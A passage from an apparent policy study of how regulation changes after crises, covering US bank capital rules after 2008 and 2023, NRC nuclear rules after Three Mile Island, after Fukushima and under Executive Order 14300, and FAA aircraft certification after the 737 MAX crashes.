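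Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, was one of the banks that benefited. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it says it will hold them until they mature. Kress explains in *Courting Crisis* (2026) that the bank moved billions of dollars of bonds into this category, and so reported strong capital ratios while its real worth was collapsing. Depositors eventually noticed and withdrew their money. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic followed on 1 May. These were three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

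The loosening was only part of the cause. The Federal Reserve's own review also blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors, and the accounting treatment predated the 2018 law.

These failures came at a good time for reformers. Federal agencies had not yet adopted the 2017 package, and Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted stronger rules. In July 2023 the agencies proposed what bankers call the Basel "endgame". It would have covered every bank with more than $100 billion in assets and made more of them include unrealised losses on bonds they might sell when calculating their capital.

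The agencies expected the 2023 proposal to raise common equity requirements by 16% across the affected banking groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banking Dive gives 19% for the biggest banks. The law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) describes a backlash that went beyond the banks. The agencies had set higher risk weights than the international standard for home loans and consumer lending, and pension funds objected to the treatment of unlisted companies. In September 2024 Barr outlined a version that would have raised requirements by about 9% for the biggest banks, but the agencies never issued it. They formally withdrew the 2023 proposal in March 2026.

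This episode counts heavily against the idea that disasters are nearly sufficient for reform. Despite a serious failure, a finished international standard and a sympathetic regulator, no new capital rule based on that standard was in force more than three and a half years later. One possible reason, based on the war-of-attrition model, is that few people outside the banks' shareholders and staff were hurt by the failure, because the government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The guarantee also prevented a wider panic.

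### The proposals of March 2026

Michelle Bowman, whom President Trump promoted to Barr's former post in 2025, loosened the rules instead. In November 2025 the agencies first lowered the leverage requirement for the eight largest banks from 5% to an average of about 3.9%. In March 2026 they issued three more proposals, which the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) summarises.

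- The largest banks would calculate their risk-weighted assets once. At present they do so twice, with standard weights and with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. The new method would end the use of internal models for credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay.
- Most other banks would get lower risk weights. The weight on company loans, for example, would fall from 100% to 95%, which would reduce the invented bank's requirement by $140 million.
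- The surcharge on the eight largest banks would fall from an average of 2.7% to 2.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

Debevoise reproduces the agencies' estimates of the cumulative effect on the largest banking groups, with each row including the changes above it. Tier 1 capital is common equity plus a few other instruments that absorb losses while a bank is still operating.

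| Change, added in turn | Common equity requirement | Tier 1 requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lower leverage ratio | no change | −2.3% |
| New Basel calculation | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Smaller surcharge | −2.4% | −3.9% |
| Easier stress tests | −4.8% | −6.0% |

The proposed version of Basel III would therefore raise requirements slightly, but the accompanying changes would more than cancel the increase. Total common equity requirements would fall from $860 billion to $818 billion. Kress puts the cut at nearly $88 billion, about twice the figure in the agencies' table. Smaller banks would get larger percentage reductions, almost 8% for those with less than $100 billion in assets.

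The proposals do keep one lesson of 2023. Banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets would have to include in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds they might sell, a change that would be phased in over five years. But Kress points out that the requirement would not cover bonds that a bank says it will hold to maturity, the category Silicon Valley Bank used.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the stress-test changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the board to vote on the main capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The board had still not voted on them in the first days of December, and the final figures may differ from the estimates.

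### Erosion or correction

Bowman (2026), in *Capital rules for the real economy*, argues that regulators overshot. She accepts that the reforms after 2008 were necessary, but says that the layers of rules came to overlap and that high capital charges on safe lending pushed mortgages and business loans towards companies outside bank regulation. She adds that requirements would remain above those of 2019.

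Her best evidence concerns the surcharge. The American formula multiplies dollar measures of a bank's size and activity by numbers the Federal Reserve fixed in 2015. If the economy grows by half in dollar terms, including inflation, and a bank grows at the same pace, these parts of its score also rise by half, even though its share of the economy has not changed. The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to review the numbers regularly, but more than ten years later it had never completed a review. This is a small case of lock-in within the reform itself, and California's fixed computing threshold in SB 53 could also go unrevised as conditions change.

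Barr, who is still a governor, cast the only vote against the March proposals. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026), he counts more than 20 significant points on which the proposals fall below the international standard. For trading risk, that standard uses the simpler calculation as a floor under the results of banks' models, whereas the American proposal would use it as a ceiling. A bank whose own model produced a higher figure could then hold the lower amount of capital.

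Governors Bowman and Barr also disagree about how much short-term funding, the kind that dried up in 2008, should count toward the largest banks' surcharge scores. The Federal Reserve meant it to make up 20% of the scores, but it turned out to make up about 30%. Bowman treats the excess as an error to remove. Barr replies that it shows the banks depend on this funding more than anyone expected, and that their reliance on it has grown since 2016. Barr's argument is stronger, because a measure of risk should rise when the risk is larger than regulators assumed.

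The order of events also favours the critics. Supporters of the lower leverage ratio said it would do little harm because the risk-based rules were strong, but a few months later the same agencies proposed to weaken those rules. Kress disputes the argument about lending too, since American banks lent more between 2009 and 2016 while raising their capital, and their share of credit rose during the first years of Basel III.

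If the changes were only corrections, they should raise some requirements and lower others, as they do for the largest banks. The requirement for losses on derivatives when the other party becomes less creditworthy, one of the gaps the crisis exposed, would roughly double to $34 billion. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, notes that giving up internal models for credit risk would leave American banks with higher charges than their foreign competitors. The proposal for smaller banks is more one-sided. Barr observes that it copies the parts of the large-bank rules that lower risk weights and mostly leaves out the parts that raise them.

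Evidence of industry pressure is easy to find but not conclusive. On the last day for comments, PYMNTS's *Banking Groups Push to Reduce Basel Proposal Capital Charges* (2026) reported that five trade groups wanted lower charges than the agencies had proposed. But the banks disagreed among themselves about the surcharge. Volkova's *Clash of titans* (2026) describes JPMorganChase and Bank of America objecting to a change that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported.

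Adjusting the surcharge for growth looks like a correction, while the lower leverage ratio, the ceiling on trading charges and the cuts for smaller banks look more like erosion. Coffee's prediction that protection weakens as memories of a crisis fade fits the direction of these changes, but they have been modest so far. A 4.8% cut would lower the hypothetical bank's capital requirement from $4.2 billion to $4.0 billion, still well above the $1.2 billion it needed under Basel II.

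### The five questions

1. Did the rules change, and was it a repair or a redesign? They changed a great deal, mostly by repair. The leverage and liquidity rules were redesigns, and so were the transfers of supervision in Britain and the euro area. If the American proposal passes, it will also end internal models for credit risk at the largest banks, a redesign that arrives 18 years after the crisis as part of a package that lowers requirements overall.

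2. How long did it take? Counting from the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, the trading rules took a little over three years to fall due, the first higher minimum took more than four, and the full buffer took more than ten. The American version of the 2017 package has no start date, since the agencies asked the public to suggest one.

3. Did the change address the cause? For 2008 it largely did, because banks now hold far more of the capital that absorbs losses and must keep cash for a run. It did not prevent the failures of 2023, when the losses came from safe bonds that the rules let a bank record at cost.

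4. Did it last? Most of the increase in common equity has lasted. Loosening began in the tenth year, with the 2018 law, and the leverage ratio, one of the few redesigned parts, has since lost more than a fifth of its strength at the largest American banks.

5. How much harm came first? A worldwide recession and huge public rescues of banks came first. Regulators had already had a cheaper warning. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had borrowed enormously, came so close to collapse that its lenders had to rescue it. The Basel Committee later cited the build-up of borrowing before that month as a forerunner of the crisis, yet the Basel II rules that it published in 2004 contained no limit on leverage.

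## Case history: US nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civilian reactors, rewrote many of its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. The new rules covered operator training, control room displays and how people near a plant would get to safety. But the agency's structure and its basic way of licensing reactors barely changed. In 2025 the NRC began a much deeper redesign, although no accident had prompted it.

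### A stuck valve

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. As designed, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

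A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down because its fuel keeps producing heat. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators did not know that any was escaping. A light on their panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. A gauge made the system look too full, and the operators had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut the emergency flow, and about half of the core melted.

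The containment building held almost all the radioactive material, and people nearby received an average dose well below that of a chest X-ray. But officials contradicted each other for days, and about 140,000 people left the area. The clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also misread the water level and cut the emergency flow. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious harm.

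Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, realised that the same mistake at a reactor on full power could leave the core without water. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell operators at its other plants to keep the emergency pumps running. Colleagues raised technical objections that nobody settled, and the instructions had still not gone out when the accident happened 13 months later. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had been pressing his own concerns about Davis-Besse. He finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before Three Mile Island.

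Davis-Besse is strong evidence against relying on near misses. Engineers knew the cause, the remedy was little more than a page of instructions, and there was no organised opposition. The warning still failed because hardly anyone outside the company and the agency had heard of it, and because the people handling it lost nothing by delaying.

### What changed after 1979

Within days of the accident, the NRC sent new instructions to owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and that spring it kept the other plants with these reactors shut until their owners had made changes. It also issued no new operating licences for nearly a year. Utilities with almost finished plants kept paying interest while they waited, so they had a strong reason to accept new requirements quickly, as the war-of-attrition model would predict.

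President Carter appointed a 12-person commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the Kemeny Commission found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had let the equipment work. It blamed their mistakes largely on poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also criticised the NRC for concentrating on large failures, such as a break in a main pipe, and neglecting small ones that operators could make worse.

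In May 1980 the NRC combined the findings of this and several other inquiries into an action plan, which led to three main groups of requirements.

- Operators. Each shift got an adviser with engineering training, and the licensing examinations became harder. A 1987 rule required operators to pass tests on a simulator.
- Control rooms. Plants had to show the real position of relief valves and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Owners also had to review the layout of the whole room and put the most important safety readings on one display.
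- Emergency planning. A rule of August 1980 made a plant's licence depend on workable plans to protect people within about 10 miles and food and water within about 50. Before the accident, the NRC had not made licences depend on state and local plans.

The two distances came from a report that the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had published in December 1978, three months before the accident. The fastest large reform therefore used a proposal that was already finished, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

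The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities announced it before the Kemeny Commission reported, and it opened in December 1979. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the heads of the other utilities but not with the public, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Utilities had good reason to monitor each other, because another accident at the worst-run plant could have led to the closure of every plant.

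### What Carter and the NRC did not adopt

The Kemeny Commission's first recommendation was to replace the NRC's five-member commission with a single administrator, whom the president would choose from outside the agency. It thought responsibility was spread too widely among five people with equal votes. This would have redesigned the agency by changing who made its decisions. Carter kept the five-member commission, but his 1980 reorganisation plan gave the chairman more control over the staff and sole authority to direct the agency's response in an emergency.

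The Kemeny Commission also wanted an outside committee to watch over the regulator. President Carter created one in 1980, but it ended the following year, after Ronald Reagan took office. The commission's request for regional stocks of potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, went unmet for two decades. In 2001 the NRC told states to consider including the drug in their emergency plans but did not require it. The commission's members could not agree on a pause in construction permits, and the House of Representatives voted one down in November 1979.

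Most of the measures the government adopted required plants to do more, while proposals to reorganise or supervise the regulator mostly failed. Congress had made a larger change to the regulator in 1974, five years before the accident. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory role to the new NRC. Congress was responding to an oil shortage and years of complaints about the conflict of interest, not to a reactor accident.

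### How well the reforms held up

The changes to training and control rooms have lasted, and plants have become more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. Some of that improvement would probably have come without the reforms, as a young industry gained experience.

Emergency planning met more resistance. The 1980 rule had unexpectedly given states and counties the power to block a plant by refusing to take part in planning. New York State and Suffolk County used it against Shoreham, a finished reactor on Long Island, after the county concluded that the area could not be evacuated safely. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a utility's own plan if local governments refused to cooperate, which took back much of the power they had gained after the accident. Shoreham still closed without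 ever operating commercially, under a deal between its owner and the state.

Utilities also complained that the NRC kept adding requirements. In 1985 the agency adopted a stricter rule on "backfits", new requirements for already licensed plants. Before imposing one, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The agency can skip this test only in a few cases, mainly when the change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public. This reaction to the post-accident reforms made later reforms harder to adopt.

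In March 2002, 23 years after Three Mile Island, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had let the plant keep running past the date by which the agency had wanted it inspected. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the corrosion, even though an earlier incident at the same plant had given warning of the Three Mile Island accident.

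### The same regulator after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The NRC appointed a task force of senior staff, which made 12 main recommendations that July. The first was to replace a patchwork of requirements for extreme events with one coherent framework. The commissioners postponed it and in 2014 rejected the version their staff had drafted, so the proposal closest to a redesign failed again.

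The practical measures came much faster. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC issued three orders. Every plant had to be able to keep its fuel cool if it lost normal power, reactors similar to Fukushima's needed stronger vents, and used-fuel pools needed better water gauges. The industry proposed to meet the first order with portable pumps and generators at each site and extra sets in Memphis and Phoenix. Plants already had some of this equipment because the NRC had required it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency's staff also wanted filters on the vents to catch radioactive material. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013, and in 2015 they dropped a rule that might have required them.

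The NRC did not approve a permanent rule until 2019. The staff's draft would have required each plant to protect its emergency equipment against up-to-date estimates of floods and earthquakes, which for many sites were worse than the estimates used decades earlier. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, along with one for regular drills. The majority relied on the backfit rule and said the NRC could still impose requirements on individual plants. The two dissenters objected that the agency had spent years calculating the real hazards and would now let plants prepare for the outdated ones. The vote had less effect in practice than in law because many plants had already adapted their equipment voluntarily, though they could drop those measures more easily than required ones.

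### A redesign without an accident

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months to finish it. POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reports that the NRC normally completes three to six rules a year and spends five to seven years on each. By May 2026, the agency was working on 33 rules. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called this "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years."

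The order mainly aims to speed up licensing. It requires decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12. According to POWER Magazine, the order states that the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. This comparison overstates the NRC's part in the decline, because orders for new reactors had collapsed before Three Mile Island as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Demand is now rising again. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) cites data centres, electric vehicles and crypto mining as reasons for the government's plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

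Some changes began before the order. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades, which can cover many kinds of design. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports new reactors, notes that Congress had required the framework in a 2019 law. That law did not follow an accident either.

The order has also started to undo a rule adopted in response to an earlier crisis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if an airliner hit them. The NRC (2026) has set expiry dates for requirements of this kind that it calls "duplicative and outdated".

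### The proposal to drop ALARA

The most disputed change concerns radiation. Plants must keep doses below fixed limits and, under a principle known as ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. The principle is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The order called the model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA.

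In its July 2026 proposal, the NRC dropped ALARA but kept the model, saying no alternative was ready for use in regulation. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains what would replace ALARA. Radiation doses are measured here in millirem, and the average American receives about 620 a year from all sources.

| Yearly dose to a member of the public from a plant | What the operator would have to do |
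|---|---|
| Below 25 millirem | Nothing more to reduce it |
| 25 to 100 millirem | Reduce it if the benefit justifies the cost |
| Above 100 millirem | Not allowed, as now |

Plants now aim to keep the dose from their waste water to 3 millirem a year or less. Pappas reports the NRC's estimate that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. On the linear model, 25 millirem a year would therefore add about 0.09 percentage points, or about one death per 1,100 people exposed to that dose throughout their lives. At 3 millirem a year, it would be about one in 9,500.

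Nieh told reporters that the NRC was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the dose limits would stay the same, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The industry's trade association says plants will keep reducing doses anyway. Plants have some reason to, since work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist whom Pappas interviewed, thinks the change is fair because operators had pushed doses as low as possible and forgotten the word "reasonably".

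Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, doubts that doses will stay low without pressure from the regulator. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told ABC News that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses in some cases. David Richardson, an epidemiologist, objects that a worker who received the full limit of 5,000 millirem every year would face far more risk than other industries accept.

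The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because the NRC kept the model in which every dose adds some risk. Under that model, there is still a reason to reduce a dose of 20 millirem when doing so costs little, but the new rule would not require it. The NRC expects the change to save the industry only $9.53 million a year, while one plant can cost more than $30 billion. That saving would hardly speed up construction, although developers of small reactors may still value clearer requirements.

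### The rules of autumn 2026 and the missed deadline

The NRC completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order on 22 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A company can now support its application with analyses and test data from a demonstration reactor authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The order called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those the other departments had already covered. The final rule is stricter, since applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and address any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

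A week later the agency finished a rule on legal challenges to licences. Newsroom America reports that the rule is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

In November the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, to new kinds of design and other important safety questions. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, had wanted to strengthen the committee. The NRC also chose a shortened procedure, which is for changes the agency considers uncontroversial, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

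In March, officials said they were on target to meet the order's deadline of 23 November, but they missed it for most of the important rules. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the NRC was planning to finish its rule on very small reactors in January 2027, and its rules on environmental reviews, radiation and reactor licensing in February. The licensing proposal alone is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026). Nieh told Murphy in September that the work would continue "well into next year". The NRC had already missed the nine-month deadline for its proposals on radiation and reactor licensing, which it published only in July, but it is still moving several times faster than usual.

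### Is the NRC still independent?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued in September 2026 that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's political independence, partly because the agency must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh replied to Murphy that the NRC follows general policies like any other executive agency but still makes its own regulatory decisions. The commission's refusal to abandon the linear no-threshold model gives Nieh's claim some support.

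White House review can delay the NRC's rules for months. The White House held the agency's proposed rule on fusion machines for 211 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The 1980 decision to keep five commissioners with staggered terms had made it difficult for one president to take over the agency quickly, but White House review lets a president influence its rules without replacing any commissioners.

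Nieh also denies that the NRC is rushing. He told POWER Magazine that much of the technical work behind the new rules had been under way for more than a decade. If so, the 2025 order resembles a crisis in that it gave officials a chance to push through proposals they already had. Even some supporters wanted more open discussion. According to an NRC letter, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked in June 2026 for a public meeting of the commissioners about the new rules.

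### A crisis is not necessary

The rewrite meets the definition of a redesign because it changes who decides, giving the White House a say and reducing the advisory committee's role. It would also change what operators have to prove about low doses of radiation. Several of the largest parts are still proposals, and the final versions may be milder. But the NRC has already gone further in reconsidering its basic design than it did after Three Mile Island, so redesign doesn't require a crisis.

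The theories in the second section explain this fairly well, through conditions that do not require an accident. A new government had taken office, industry had been asking for lighter rules for years, and new demand for electricity made slow licensing more expensive.

The case is much weaker evidence on whether a government would tighten entrenched rules in a quiet period. Reactor developers are organised and stand to gain a lot from faster licences, while the people who might receive slightly higher radiation doses are scattered and mostly unaware. An AI developer that found a safety law burdensome could hope for a similar rewrite without a disaster, but people who thought the same law too weak would have a harder time. Their closest precedent here is the 1974 split, which reorganised the regulator but did not itself make reactor rules stricter.

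### The five questions

| Question | After Three Mile Island | After Fukushima | Under Executive Order 14300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it a repair or a redesign? | Mostly repair, though emergency planning gave local governments new power | Repair | Redesign, with major parts unfinished |
| How long did it take? | Days for new instructions, 17 months for the emergency planning rule, eight years for simulator tests | One year for the orders, eight and a half for the rule | 17 months to finish the first major reactor rule, and about 21 for the radiation rule if it is on schedule |
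| Did it address the cause? | Largely, for training and control rooms | Partly, because the rule leaves out the updated hazards | There was no accident, and the target was slow licensing |
| Did it last? | Most of it did, but the NRC cut back local governments' power in 1987 | The equipment has stayed, but the commissioners weakened the permanent rule before adopting it | It is too early to tell |
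| How much harm came first? | A ruined reactor and a mass evacuation, after a near miss that changed nothing | Three meltdowns in another country | None |

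## Case history: aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, for the same reason. The first crash killed 189 people, but the model kept flying under the same rules. Regulators around the world grounded it after the second crash, which killed 157. In December 2020 Congress passed a law changing how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves new designs. The FAA has since carried out much of that law, often late, but manufacturers' own employees still do a lot of the approval work on its behalf.

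### Three certificates and who signs them

An airliner needs three separate approvals, as Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, explains.

| Certificate | What it covers | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | Once per model, with amendments for later versions |
| Production certificate | The factory's ability to build that design reliably | Once per manufacturer and design, followed by audits |
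| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | For every aircraft, before it enters service |

The two crashes exposed a failure in how the MAX's design was approved, while the panel that blew out of a MAX in January 2024 exposed a failure in the factory. The authority that Boeing regained in July 2026 covers only the sign-off of finished aircraft.

A manufacturer that updates an old model can apply to amend the model's type certificate, and the FAA then examines the changes instead of the whole aircraft. The FAA can also excuse the new version from a current rule if the manufacturer shows that the design is equally safe in another way. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it.

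American regulators have relied on private individuals to test and inspect aircraft since the 1920s. Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a unit of employees on the manufacturer's payroll carries out tasks for the FAA. Before the crashes, manufacturers did more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to a government audit reported in AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. The FAA says delegating the work frees its staff for new technology and the most safety-critical questions. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliners, had about 40 employees in 2021.

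In a law signed in October 2018, about three weeks before the first crash, Congress directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate.

### How the flight-control software passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some rare conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

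Boeing had an early warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's files.

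In March 2016, after the first test flights, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds, but did not redo its analysis of the effects of a sensor failure. Courthouse News, citing an official timeline, reported that FAA staff involved in the test flights knew of the change but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. That September, the FAA delegated approval of the flight-control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. The agency concentrated on features it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

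The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee inferred that a process that could approve this aircraft needed changing. But Boeing had also withheld information, and in January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A better process would have helped only if it also made such deception harder.

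### Five months between the crashes

On the evening of 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with repeated nose-down commands, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, encountered the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea.

The FAA understood the basic problem within days. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, which did not mention MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the software a few days later. At a meeting on 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix might take about six weeks.

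By early December the FAA had estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its own limit. Over 30 years, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft could have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even if pilots had read the directive.

The estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The table shows how much the predicted number of crashes depends on this assumption. Its figures assume that crashes are spread evenly across aircraft and years, and apply the resulting rate to the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019. The seven months run from December 2018 to July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix.

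| Share of crews that fail to cope | Crashes over 30 years | Expected crashes in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

If one crew in 100 failed to handle the fault, as the FAA assumed, the chance of another crash before July was around 2%, which helps explain why officials thought they could wait. But one of the two Lion Air crews that had met the fault had already crashed. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and neither crew knew that MCAS existed, but they didn't support the FAA's figure. The FAA was again counting on pilots to make up for the design, the same mistake that had let MCAS through certification.

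Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended this reliance on pilots. He told the committee's investigators that what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash had not seriously concerned him, because the cockpit was designed on the assumption that pilots would step in. In February 2019 he and his colleagues described the crash to two House leaders as a "one-off". The FAA had also just reviewed its certification of MCAS and found no violation of its rules. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the crashes, which put more people at risk while the fix was pending.

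The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after, but the FAA did not ground it until 13 March. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports the inspector general's finding that the agency waited for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

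More people died in the first crash, so the death toll can't explain why the second had so much more effect. One possible explanation, from the war-of-attrition model, is that Boeing went on delivering aircraft after the first crash, while the grounding after the second stopped deliveries until regulators were satisfied. Foreign regulators also ended the FAA's sole control over the decision, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. But the second crash was also strong evidence that the first had not been a freak event, and there is no way to separate the effect of that evidence from the other effects in this case.

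### What the 2020 act required and what the FAA has done

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Most of the act required the FAA to write rules and policies, and the agency missed the deadlines for many of them.

| Requirement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for appealing certification decisions | February 2021 | In force from January 2023 |
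| An expert panel on delegation and safety culture | January 2021 | Appointed in January 2023 |
| A new rule on analysing system failures | December 2022 | Published in August 2024 |
| A rule making manufacturers run safety management systems | January 2023 | Published in April 2024, with full compliance due by May 2027 |

When the Senate Commerce Committee asked for an audit of the FAA's progress, it pointed out that the appeals procedure was supposed to take 60 days. The last rule in the table requires a company to look for hazards systematically instead of waiting for accidents. The FAA had started work on such a rule in 2014, and Boeing had promised to adopt such a system in a 2015 settlement. But the FAA had not published a proposed rule by September 2021, and even with a law requiring one, the final version took more than three years.

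#### Disclosure

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA how automated flight controls work and how they can fail, and must report important new information as they discover it. These requirements directly address the 2016 change to MCAS. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists a policy that requires manufacturers seeking to change an existing model to describe all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. Another policy classifies any change that appreciably affects airworthiness as "major". In August 2023, the agency was still collecting comments on part of its disclosure guidance. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the price of an airliner, but individuals who knowingly make false statements can also lose their pilot's licence.

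#### Limits on delegation

The act repealed the 2018 instructions to make full use of delegation. The FAA must approve every new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit, and it may not delegate certain safety findings until it has checked the underlying assumptions about pilots. In October 2021 it ordered its staff to start reviewing nominees to these units and to assign advisers to Boeing and two engine makers. It has also set up a permanent office to oversee delegation, and it uses independent experts more widely to review new designs.

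The expert panel made 53 recommendations in 2024, and the FAA accepted all of them. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety, and that some employees feared retaliation for raising concerns.

The least finished reform concerns the rules for changing old designs. These rules allow companies to keep amending an old certificate, which is how a design from 1967 became the MAX. Congress told the FAA to revise them so that the agency would judge how changes to an aircraft work together, but the inspector general's recommendation to update them is still open.

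#### Assumptions about pilots

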